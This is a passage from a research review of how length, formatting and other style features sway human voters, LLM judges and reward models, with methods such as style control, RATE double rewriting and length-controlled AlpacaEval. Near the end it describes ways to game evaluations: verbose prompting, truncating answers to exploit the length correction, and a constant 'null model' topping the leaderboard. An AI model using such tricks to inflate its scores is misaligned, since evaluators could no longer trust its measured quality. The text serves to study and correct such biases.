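Li and colleagues hoped that adjusted strengths would better reflect a model's intrinsic ability. *What Wins a Vote?* checks this by comparing the Compar:IA rankings with those from seven benchmarks that don't use votes. If style distorts the raw ranking, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to the benchmark rankings. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order.

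| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw | Formatting controlled | All features controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

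Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with every benchmark, and controlling for all the features lowered it with six of the seven, but none of the changes is statistically clear. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and has the most models in common, formatting control changed the correlation by −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.079 to +0.054. The interval for LiveBench runs from −0.485 to +0.097. Many of the same models appear in several comparisons, so the seven results are weaker evidence than seven independent tests would be.

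The comparison also leaves out some of the models whose ranks changed most. Compar:IA's live leaderboard applies style control by default, and in July 2026 the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but neither model was among the 38 matched to the Epoch index.

Controlling for style could lower agreement with benchmarks if capable models also write in ways that voters like. Fradkin and colleagues found some support for this in Arena's votes, where models with higher benchmark scores were more popular, but the link was about half as strong when the regression included the properties of their answers. More capable models may be popular partly because of better formatting as well as greater accuracy, and style control would remove the part due to formatting.

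These results are evidence against the claim that style control makes a ranking a better measure of capability, but they do not rule out a small improvement. Benchmarks in mathematics, science and code are also an incomplete standard for an arena where people ask about recipes and cover letters. The accuracy of the answers that voters read would be a more relevant standard.

### How much accuracy counts

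Fradkin and colleagues had a language model, GLM 5.2, score every answer in their Arena data for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. They then estimated how an average user would choose between two answers that differed in only one respect. An answer scoring 10 would beat one scoring 7 57% of the time, while a 7 would beat a 3 73% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 60% of the time. Serious errors strongly affect how people vote, but the difference between a good answer and a perfect one matters less to them than a typical difference in length.

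These figures depend on the judge, GLM 5.2. If it gives higher accuracy scores to answers that are long or sound confident, some of the reward for style will be counted as a reward for accuracy. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put an estimated 81% of answers in the same accuracy band (low, middle or high) as GLM 5.2. This is reasonable agreement, but the two judges could share a bias.

Length was also the strongest feature in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, which analyses ratings from PRISM, a survey of 1,396 people who scored answers from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer got 5.6 more points. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusals or disclaimers lowered the score by 2.1. The model's identity and the answer's position on the screen explained 19.5% of the variance in ratings within a conversation. Adding twelve features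 of the text raised this to 25.6%, but some of them, such as relevance to the prompt, concern substance. Length, formatting, tone and refusals together added about three percentage points to what the other features explained.

In later turns of the survey, participants rated two answers from the same model, so neither could win because of the model's general quality. The weights from the first turn correctly predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, which is clearly better than chance but leaves most choices unexplained.

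In Compar:IA, bold and vocabulary variety had larger coefficients than length did, which seems to conflict with the other studies. The main reason may be that Compar:IA measured length as the plain difference in tokens, so 200 extra tokens count the same in a short answer as in a long one. When it split the votes between shorter and longer answers, extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% per standard deviation for the shorter ones and by only 6.3% for the longer ones. The other studies used relative differences or logarithms, which allow extra tokens to matter less in longer answers. Compar:IA's answers were also much longer, with a median of 691 tokens, compared with 57 words in PRISM, where most readers may have wanted longer answers.

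### Opposite tastes

A single coefficient per feature describes an average voter. Fradkin and colleagues instead assumed that users' taste for each feature follows a normal distribution, and estimated its mean and spread. For tables, the mean was 0.16 and the standard deviation 0.78. On average, an answer with a table wins 54% of votes against an otherwise identical answer without one. But because zero is only about 0.2 standard deviations below the mean, 42% of users would prefer the answer without the table. For emoji, 46% of users dislike them. Users agree more about length, with only 9% preferring shorter answers.

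The researchers treated every vote as if it came from a different person, so they couldn't tell whether a voter's tastes were lasting or passing. For example, someone who likes tables in a laptop comparison but dislikes them in a poem would look like two people with opposite tastes.

PRISM's repeated ratings make that separation possible. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the stable part of that weight had a standard deviation of 0.17 across participants. If those weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants favour shorter answers, the same share as in the Arena data. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations also rewarded length less, so people seem to know their own preferences.

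Learning an individual's taste is much harder than showing that tastes differ. With a median of six conversations per person, the weights estimated from two halves of someone's history correlated at only about 0.02. A model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information improved this by 0.13 percentage points, while replacing the linear model with a more flexible one improved it by 1.11 points.

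*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users and found that, on average, these correlated at only 0.04 with the overall ranking. This result is hard to interpret because some users had cast just 25 votes across 20 models. Each model would then appear two or three times on average, which is far too few to rank them. With Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust it gradually, the same votes gave an average correlation of 0.43, so the first figure must depend heavily on the method. It would be useful to compare these users with simulated users who have identical tastes and cast the same numbers of votes. The simulated users' rankings would also differ from the overall one, and only disagreement beyond that level would be evidence of personal taste.

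A style-controlled ranking can't reflect differences in taste between users. If nearly half of users dislike emoji, subtracting the average advantage that emoji give in votes produces a ranking that suits neither those users nor the rest.

### Voters and human-like prose

In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured how human an answer sounds by using GPT-2, an early language model, to compare the text's probability after "He said" or "She said" with its probability after "It said". For example, "Hello!" is more likely after "She said", and computer code is more likely after "It said". In all five preference datasets they examined, the preferred answers sounded less human on average. The largest gap was 4%, in PRISM. Among replies to greetings, the preferred answers sounded more human, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

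This fits the experiment in *Too Good to Be Real?*, where annotators often preferred answers they judged less human-like. It also connects votes to Biber's first dimension, which runs from involved to informational prose. Texts that score high on Cheng and colleagues' measure have many personal pronouns and verbs, much like involved prose, while texts that score low have long words and sentences, much like informational prose.

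The comparison holds the prompt fixed but not the model or the content, and many of the losing answers came from weak early models. One of these models, when asked its age, said it was 30 years old. That answer sounds more human but is false, and it lost to one from a model that said it was an AI. In a follow-up, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B to sound less human. Annotators preferred the new version's answers on 40% of prompts and the original's on 36%, a difference too small to rule out chance. Readers may dislike padding and false claims to feelings more than they dislike a conversational style.

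### What Biber's features could add

The regressions on votes include few grammatical features. Fradkin and colleagues used 13 features, nearly all of them for length, formatting, tone and hedging. The Compar:IA study added vocabulary variety and sentence length. None of these measures how often an answer uses nominalisations or contractions, although such features are among those that best distinguish chat models from people. Adding them could test whether voters prefer informational prose, and whether they still prefer it when it is friendly. Tone and involvement belong in the regression as separate features, because a cheerful answer can be dense with nouns and a blunt one can be full of "you" and "don't".

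Adding all 67 would make the problem of correlated features worse. It would be better to reduce them to a few dimensions first, using only part of the votes, and add the difference between the two answers on each dimension. Researchers could then fit four regressions in turn:

1. model strengths only
2. strengths, length and markdown
3. strengths, length, markdown and judged accuracy
4. all of these and the style dimensions

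If the dimensions matter, the fourth regression should predict new votes better than the third. The new votes can't be ones used to fit the regressions or find the dimensions, because extra features always improve the fit to old votes. Fradkin and colleagues set aside 10% of their data, or 12,921 votes, for such a test. With that many votes, an accuracy of 64% is uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points, more than half of the 0.7-point gain from length and language in the French study. Comparing the regressions' predicted probabilities vote by vote would be more sensitive than comparing their overall accuracy.

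Every version of the test has to include model strengths. Otherwise a style dimension could seem to predict votes just because the best models write in a similar way. Comparing two answers from the same model, as in PRISM, is a stricter check because the model's strength cancels out.

The test should also keep all of a user's votes on the same side of the split, so that fitting a user's tastes in training can't improve the test score. The standard errors should also account for correlation between votes from the same user. Suppose each user casts ten votes and the errors for one user's votes correlate at 0.1. The variance of an estimate can then be up to 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what it would be with independent votes, and its standard error up to 1.4 times as large. A coefficient that seemed to be 2.5 standard errors from zero might be only 1.8 standard errors from zero after the correction.

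None of the main datasets is ideal for this test. PRISM identifies its participants, but its typical answer, at 57 words, is too short for reliable counts of most grammatical features. Compar:IA has long answers but no user identifiers, and its French texts would need their own dimensions. The Arena conversations that Fradkin and colleagues used are in English, and the answers average 800 tokens, though a tenth have 81 or fewer. An older Arena release, used by Gârbacea and colleagues, does identify its 13,383 voters. Researchers could fit the dimensions on the newer answers and use the older votes to check how much ignoring repeat voters understates the uncertainty.

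## Using rewritten answers to find what style causes

A regression on votes can't show whether bold type wins votes, because a model may use more bold when it has more points to make. In the French votes, *What Wins a Vote?* found that a model's raw rating had a correlation of 0.60 with its average use of bold, headings and lists. We would expect that correlation if formatting sways voters or if better models format more.

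More votes of the same kind wouldn't show what style causes. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) prove a version of this for panels of judges. Suppose one judge scores only quality, another scores only formatting, and the two properties vary independently and by the same amount. If the judges swapped roles, their scores would follow the same distribution, so no number of scores could show which judge was measuring quality. Reformatting the answers without changing their content would show it, because only the formatting judge's scores would change.

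### Three ways that style can relate to quality

Style can be a confounder, which influences the evaluator separately from quality but is correlated with it. It can also be a mediator, through which quality affects the reader, or part of quality itself, as when a user asks for a polite email.

Suppose two models each write 100 answers, and readers score them out of ten. These scores are invented.

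| | With headings | Without headings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 (80 answers) | 7 (20 answers) | 8.6 |
| Model B | 8 (20 answers) | 6 (80 answers) | 6.4 |

Model A leads by 2.2 points. Among answers with the same format, it leads by 1 point, so adjusting for headings removes 1.2 points of the lead.

If headings please readers without helping them, the adjustment is right, because A's content is one point better and A was getting another 1.2 points for using headings more often. But if A uses more headings because it is better at dividing up a subject, and the headings help readers find the step they need, then A's answers are 2.2 points more useful. In that case the adjustment over-corrects, removing over half of A's advantage. The votes fit both explanations, which is why *What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

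The headings might also have no effect on the scores. Perhaps both models use them when they have more to explain, and the extra explanation earns the two points. Adding headings to the plain answers would test this. If the scores stayed the same, something else about the answers with headings must have earned the points. If the scores rose by two points, the headings would be the cause, but we still wouldn't know whether they helped anyone.

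To find out what readers learned, researchers would have to test them, because readers' own ratings may not reflect it. Participants in *ReLay* (2026) rated personalised plain-language summaries above expert-written ones on nine measures of quality, but their ratings were unrelated to how well they understood the summaries.

Penalising style is a mistake when style is part of quality, even if it strongly affects the score. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) discusses judges that rate how appropriate language learners' requests are. Giving a reason or an apology makes a request more appropriate and also longer, so penalising length would penalise politeness. The tutorial instead tests whether judges reward length more than human raters do. In its simulated data, an extra ten words or so raised the judges' score by 0.23 points more than it raised the human raters' score. This test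 assumes that the human raters don't overvalue length.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that methods for removing length bias often over-correct. Its target for reward models on maths questions is only that length should make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed, so that a wrong answer never wins by being longer or shorter.

### Rewriting an answer twice

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that we can never observe both outcomes for the same case. For example, a patient either takes a drug or doesn't. Reward models are easier to study because they can score two versions of the same answer, and scoring the first doesn't affect the score of the second. Ideally, the two versions would differ in only one attribute. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls generating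 such versions intractable and uses a language model to approximate them.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a way to correct for some of the flaws in these approximations. Let W be 1 if an answer has some attribute, such as being long, and 0 if it doesn't. *R*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y*. The naive estimate of the attribute's effect ignores everything else about the answers:

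naive estimate = mean reward when W = 1 − mean reward when W = 0

If long answers also tend to be correct, this estimate credits length with the reward for correctness.

A better method is to rewrite each answer and compare the two versions. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, with instructions to make an answer longer or shorter, for example, and change nothing else. If Re(*y*, *w*) is the rewrite of *y* with the attribute set to *w*, the single-rewrite estimate for each answer is

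*R*(*y*) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)) if *y* has the attribute

*R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(*y*) if it doesn't

But GPT-4o also corrected spelling, removed stray HTML tags, tidied lists and made the prose slightly more formal. A rewriter generates the whole answer again, so its own tendencies can affect every sentence. Only one of the two versions contains these changes, so the difference in reward combines their effect with the attribute's.

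RATE therefore rewrites the rewrite, setting the attribute back to its original value, and compares the two rewritten texts:

*R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)) if *y* has the attribute

*R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0)) if it doesn't

The estimated effect is the average over all the answers. GPT-4o has now rewritten both texts, so its unrequested changes should appear in both and cancel out.

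One answer that Reber and colleagues print is a forum post on the advantages of solid-state drives. The post runs its points together with dashes, and GPT-4o turned them into a proper list. The scores come from ArmoRM, a reward model.

| Version | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | shorter | 0.13385 |
| Rewrite | longer | 0.17354 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | shorter | 0.16327 |

The single-rewrite estimate is 0.17354 − 0.13385 = 0.03969. RATE's estimate is 0.17354 − 0.16327 = 0.01027. About three quarters of the apparent effect of length in this example therefore came from other changes the rewrite made. Individual answers vary a lot, but the estimates for the eight randomly chosen answers in the same table show a similar pattern, averaging 0.019 for single rewrites and 0.002 for RATE.

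The cancellation depends on two assumptions. Let Z be everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and let *v* be everything it may change by accident, such as spelling. The first assumption is that the reward is a sum of two separate parts:

*R* = *f*(W, Z) + *g*(*v*)

The second is that every rewrite draws *v* from the same distribution, whatever the text was like before and whichever way the attribute changed. The expected difference between the two rewritten texts is then

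*f*(1, Z) + mean *g* − *f*(0, Z) − mean *g* = *f*(1, Z) − *f*(0, Z)

which is the effect of the attribute alone. The procedure is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### How RATE performed in tests

To check RATE against a known answer, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as if it were a reward model. Length alone shouldn't make the classifier rate a film review as more positive, so the true effect of length should be close to zero. They took samples of about 9,000 reviews and strengthened the correlation between length and positive sentiment until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate became large, while RATE's stayed near zero.

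Another test used an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a review begins with a vowel. The reviews beginning with a vowel also contained scrambled words. One that starts "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" scored 0.064. GPT-4o changed the first word to "Picture" and fixed the spelling, and the score rose to 0.096. When it changed the first word back to "Imagine", the score was 0.095. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would imply that the vowel lowered the score by 0.032. RATE compares the two rewrites instead, which gives a difference of 0.001.

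In a third test, which estimated the effect of helpfulness, the researchers sampled answers so that helpfulness was increasingly correlated with complexity. The naive estimate rose as the correlation grew, while both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, and RATE's varied less. This shows that RATE resists misleading correlations in the data, but it doesn't show that its estimate is the right size, because a rewriter that always made the same mistake would also give steady results.

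The methods also disagreed about real reward models. The naive estimates were larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. One of the models, OffsetBias, was designed to correct several biases in an earlier one. According to RATE, it no longer rewarded length but had begun to penalise complexity, so correcting a bias about one feature of style can create a bias about another.

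### When the unwanted changes don't cancel

Adding formatting may cause more unwanted edits than removing it. Suppose headings raise an answer's score by 0.01. When the rewriter adds headings, it also writes an introductory sentence that raises the score by 0.02, but when it removes headings, it changes nothing else. If the original answer had no headings, both rewrites contain the new sentence, and RATE correctly gives 0.01. If the original had headings, only the second rewrite contains the new sentence, and RATE gives 0.03. A gap between the estimates for these two groups of answers is therefore a warning sign of unwanted edits, though the true effect may also differ between the groups.

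Some asymmetries in the rewriter leave no gap between the two groups' estimates. If the rewriter makes prose more formal when it adds headings and more casual when it removes them, both groups of answers give the same wrong estimate of the headings' effect. Reading samples of both kinds of rewrite is the simplest way to notice this.

The assumption that the reward is a sum fails when the value of an accidental change depends on the attribute. Suppose every rewrite makes the prose more formal, and the reward model rewards formality only in text with headings. Both texts RATE compares are formal, but only the one with headings gets a higher reward for it. RATE would then measure the effect of headings on prose in GPT-4o's style, which may be larger than their effect on the original answers.

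A rewrite can also destroy content that the next rewrite can't restore. In an example from Reber and colleagues, an answer about treatments for anxiety scored 0.164. GPT-4o was told to make it less helpful and produced "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. It was then told to make that rewrite more helpful, but it hadn't seen the user's question, so it asked for more details and scored 0.040. RATE compares the two rewrites and so estimates that helpfulness lowers the reward by 0.007. Comparing the original answer with the first rewrite gives a more believable estimate, that helpfulness raises the reward by 0.117. Restoring an attribute by rewriting works better for formatting than for attributes that involve substance.

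*Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses a placebo to control for the side effects of editing. It measures how much a model's accuracy falls when the researchers mask the correct answer in the text it reads, then subtracts the effect of masking a different span. For restyled chat answers, a similar placebo would be a rewrite with no request to change the style. Comparing it with the original would show how much the rewriter's habits change the evaluator's score.

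### Styles that don't suit the content

Researchers who work with existing texts often try to compare answers that are alike in everything except the attribute they are studying. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) explains why adjusting for the whole text fails. Answers with the same text either all have headings or all lack them, so there is nothing to compare. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) shows that the problem can persist when researchers replace the text with a numerical summary learned by a model, because the summary also encodes the attribute. Researchers need to adjust for an answer's content without also adjusting for its style, but the two are hard to separate.

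Rewriting can produce the missing version, but sometimes no sensible version exists. One answer in the complexity experiment was the single word "Drama". GPT-4o's complex version begins "Drama, in its myriad forms and multifaceted expressions", and the reward fell from 0.098 to 0.068. If the user only wanted the genre of a film, the longer text answers a different question. In another example, GPT-4o had to give a negative tone to a neutral question about folding clothes so that they were "always the same size", and it changed the phrase to "annoyingly the same size".

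When a rewritten answer is odd, a low score measures that oddness rather than the evaluator's dislike of complexity or negativity. Reber and colleagues looked for these cases and used only data in which the attribute consistently made sense. Researchers should also report which answers they leave out, because the estimate applies only to answers that could plausibly appear in either style.

### Checking the restyled answers

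Before using restyled answers, researchers need to check that they make the same claims as the originals. Shin and Sala used a published set of restyled answers in which GPT-4 had added rich formatting. One original reads "Night and day occur due to the Earth's rotation on its axis." The restyled version adds bold type and an emoji, but also a new sentence about daylight. A judge that prefers the restyled version may do so because of the added information rather than the formatting.

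A program can compare the numbers, names and negations in two versions of an answer. A person or model can list the claims in each and look for any that are missing, new or stronger, such as "may mean it needs water" becoming "means it needs water". They should also check the tone, because *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, warns that the models' tendency to sound positive could turn an argument against something into one in favour of it.

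A model that checks rewritten answers shouldn't be the one that wrote them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used two models to independently score rewrites of 50 pairs of answers for making the requested change and changing little else. One of the models, GPT-5-mini, had also written the rewrites, so the other model's scores are better evidence.

The safest edits leave the wording unchanged. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests four biases by adding a short note before or after an otherwise unchanged answer. A program can also strip the markdown from an answer without changing a word, although a table or nested list may become harder to follow. For edits to the prose itself, the same study had people confirm that the quality hadn't significantly declined. With few examples, this check could miss a real decline, so researchers should report the size of the difference and its uncertainty.

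The edit should also leave the other dimensions of style unchanged. When Cho and colleagues asked models to be friendlier, most became less professional, and a rewriter may have the same problem. Scoring every answer on all the style dimensions before and after the edit would show whether it does. If a request for warmth also makes the prose much more involved, the experiment measures the combined effect of both changes, and researchers should report it as a combined effect.

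Using several rewriters shows whether a result depends on one model's habits. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), each rewriter turned every paper into 12 versions, raising and lowering each of six style dimensions. Each version was made from the original, so mistakes couldn't build up from one edit to the next. Even if the rewriters agree, the result could still depend on habits they share, such as the heavy use of nominalisations that Reinhart and colleagues found in all the chat models they tested. The rewriter should also be a different model from the judge, because judges tend to favour their own writing. Shin and Sala's rewriter, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of their judges.

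Even imperfect rewrites can be useful. Shin and Sala measured how much restyling changed each judge's scores, then combined the judges, relying less on those whose scores changed most. On a set of Arena votes, their method agreed with the voters 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the best method that used no rewrites. They needed only 32 pairs for each kind of edit, though they also used some labelled examples to choose the edits and settings. Their analysis shows that flawed edits do the most harm when the true effect of style is small. Collecting more pairs reduces random error but not the error caused by flawed edits.

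### Randomising what voters see

Reading one version of an answer affects how a person judges the other, so experiments on voters have to assign different versions to different people at random. In August 2024, Li and colleagues announced plans for randomised trials of length and markdown, but no arena appears to have published one.

An arena could do this in its ordinary comparisons. For each answer, its software would toss a coin and show the text either with its markdown or as plain paragraphs with the same words. The regression would look much like style control:

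log odds of A beating B = *a* − *b* + *g*(*t*A − *t*B)

Here *t* is 1 if the voter sees the markdown and 0 if not. A coin flip sets *t*, so *t* can't be systematically related to the quality of the answer, and *g* measures how showing the markdown affects votes.

If markdown raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 52%, an experiment would need about 4,900 votes in which only one answer kept its markdown to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If separate coin tosses decided whether each answer kept its markdown, about half of all votes would meet that condition. The experiment would then need about 9,800 votes in total, which is a small number for Arena, and more if many answers had no markdown to remove.

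The arena could also ask some voters a question they should be able to answer after reading the model's response, and record how long they take. The combined results would help distinguish the ways formatting can relate to quality.

| Effect of showing markdown | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No change in votes | the winning answers had better content, or another feature that voters liked |
| More votes, no gain in understanding or speed | markdown is a separate influence on votes |
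| More votes, and better or faster understanding | markdown helps the content reach the reader |

Such an experiment could also test the prediction in *What Wins a Vote?* that adding or removing bold and headings changes votes more after one message than after several. For a fair test, the arena would have to assign the number of messages at random too.

Length is harder to randomise than markdown because software can't shorten an answer without choosing what to cut. Testing the effect of length therefore requires rewritten answers and the checks that go with them.

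Several smaller experiments have varied the writing that people see. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had improved, especially for clarity and excitement, but the improvements may have changed substance as well as style. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people chose abstracts edited by a language model 45% of the time, and chose human-written and fully generated abstracts 27–28% of the time each. This preference came from participants who knew how each abstract had been written, while those who had to guess showed no significant preference. An arena should therefore not tell voters which answers it has reformatted. It should also display both answers at the same speed, because *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) found that the way AI text appears on the screen affects how good people think it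 is.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to isolating style. Participants chose between two variants of a text, one of which had more of the words that preference training has probably made common in chat models. In about 4,000 choices, they picked the variant with more of these words 52.4% of the time. When that variant contained the word "nuanced", they picked it only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because the word stood out.

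## Working out how much of length bias is bias

Length is the easiest property of an answer to measure, and researchers have studied its effect on evaluators more than any other style feature's. Judges, reward models and voters all tend to favour longer answers. This preference is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds what the additional content justifies.

### Training that rewards length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the benefit of preference training comes from length. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 7B models to write answers that a reward model scored highly. The answers became longer on all three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of general questions with human preferences, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

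The researchers sorted the answers from before and after training into 20-token length bands and compared the rewards within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The rest came from answers moving into longer bands, which got higher rewards anyway. On RLCD, a set of conversations with machine-made preferences, 27% of the gain remained. On Stack, a set of technical questions with upvotes from a forum, 53% remained. Stack's answers were already close to the maximum length, so they had little room to grow.

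Next, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, any 78-token answer gets 0.5 and any 156-token answer gets 1. The table shows how often language models, used in place of human annotators, rated each method's answers above the original model's.

| Dataset | Learned reward model | Length formula | Longest of eight original answers |
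|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The formula did about as well as the learned reward model, but the last column shows that length alone doesn't explain why. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a penalty for straying from the original model kept the trained model from reaching the target length by repeating itself, so it learned to write more descriptive answers. If so, rewarding length also changed the content.

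### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers with baseline answers, also by GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's score is its win rate. The benchmark's designers originally did not control for length because human annotators, like the judge, tended to prefer longer answers. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu, always picking the longer answer agreed with the majority of annotators 62.2% of the time, while individual annotators agreed with the majority 65.7% of the time.

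The preference made the benchmark easy to game. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%. They corrected the scores with a regression that resembles Arena's style control:

log odds of beating the baseline = (*a* − *b*) + *g* tanh(*d* / *s*) + *kh*

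The first term is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline. In the second, *d* is the model's length minus the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, and *g* is how much length affects the judge's choices for this model. In the third, *h* is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and *k* accounts for the model doing better or worse on hard instructions than the baseline does. The researchers estimate *h* once from all the models and the other values separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores.

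The tanh function limits how large the length term can get. If *s* is 200 words, an answer 200 words longer than the baseline's gets a value of 0.76, one 400 words longer gets 0.96, and one 800 words longer gets almost exactly 1, so the first extra paragraph changes the term much more than the fifth. The function is also symmetrical, so swapping the model and the baseline only reverses the term's sign, and their win rates still add to 100%.

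To get the corrected score, the researchers set *d* to zero for every instruction, which removes the length term, and average the predicted win rates. Suppose a model has a strength of −0.2 relative to the baseline, *g* is 1, *k* is 0, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. Its log odds of winning are −0.2 + 0.76 = 0.56, a win rate of 64%. With *d* at zero, the log odds are −0.2, a win rate of 45%. The second figure estimates the model's win rate if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

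The correction made the benchmark harder to game. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranged from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when detailed. Averaged over models, the variation between the concise, ordinary and detailed versions fell from 25% to 10% of the score. The rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). An older version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. The models that fell furthest were open ones trained with human feedback, perhaps because their developers had optimised them for the benchmark.

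Arena did not yet control for style, so the 0.98 is a correlation with the raw preferences of voters, who also favour length. It suggests that the judge overvalued length compared with the voters, but it can't show whether the voters gave length the right weight.

Length control also created a new way to game the win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good answers that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to the short answers' length, so the corrected win rate was 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. Penalising large values of *g* reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

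The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest. Klu reports that the leaderboard was last updated in December 2024 and contains no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. The top entry, with a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, is a "null model" from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) that gives every instruction the same irrelevant answer. The length correction can't stop this attack because the attack doesn't depend on length.

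### When the longer answer deserves to win

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Here are four possible answers.

| | 10 words | 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Two points | Blot the stain, then rinse the shirt in cold water. | Great question! The first thing to do is blot the stain. Then you can rinse the shirt in cold water. |
| Four points | Blot, rinse cold and don't tumble-dry, because heat sets stains. | Blot the stain, then rinse the shirt in cold water. Keep it out of the dryer, because heat sets stains. |

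Both answers on the right are twice as long as the one at the top left. The padded answer gives the same advice as the short one, while the fuller answer adds advice that could save the shirt.

Suppose the padded answer beats the short two-point answer in 55% of comparisons and the fuller answer beats it in 80%. Those are leads of 0.20 and 1.39 in log odds. A regression on length alone can't distinguish the two cases. If they are equally common, the longer answer wins 67.5% of the time, and the regression estimates the effect of length as 0.73. Subtracting 0.73 lowers the padded answer's win rate from 55% to 37% and the fuller answer's from 80% to 66%. But only 0.20 of the 0.73 is a preference for words without content, so the correction penalises padding too much and removes part of the lead that the fuller answer gained from its content.

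The same table can separate added claims from added words. Comparing answers within a row holds the claims fixed and changes the number of words, and comparing within a column does the opposite. To build such a table for real answers, a researcher would list the claims in each answer, merge any that repeat each other, and mark which are true and relevant to the question. Counting the claims would treat them all as equally useful, so it would help to decide in advance what the user needs to know. For a wine stain, the warning about the dryer probably matters more than the reason for it.

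### Information instead of length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly reward the information in longer answers. They treat an answer's quality as the sum of two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. Pasting the same answer three times triples its length but adds no information, and the judge preferred the original. In another test, GPT-4 Turbo answered AlpacaEval's instructions at five different lengths.

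| Average words | Information mass | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 364 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 414 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 435 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 447 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 456 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The longest answers have more than six times as many words as the shortest, but only about a quarter more information as measured by entropy. The raw win rate falls for the longest answers, so the judge didn't simply choose the longest text. However, entropy is an imperfect measure of useful information, because a false statement can also be unpredictable.

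Hu and colleagues then asked 25 people who work with language models to make the same comparisons as the judge. In one version the baseline was AlpacaEval's usual answer, and in the other it was an answer in the same 200-word length range as the one being tested. The last row is for a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| GPT-4 Turbo's instructions | People, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched baseline | Judge, matched baseline |
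|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant, logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

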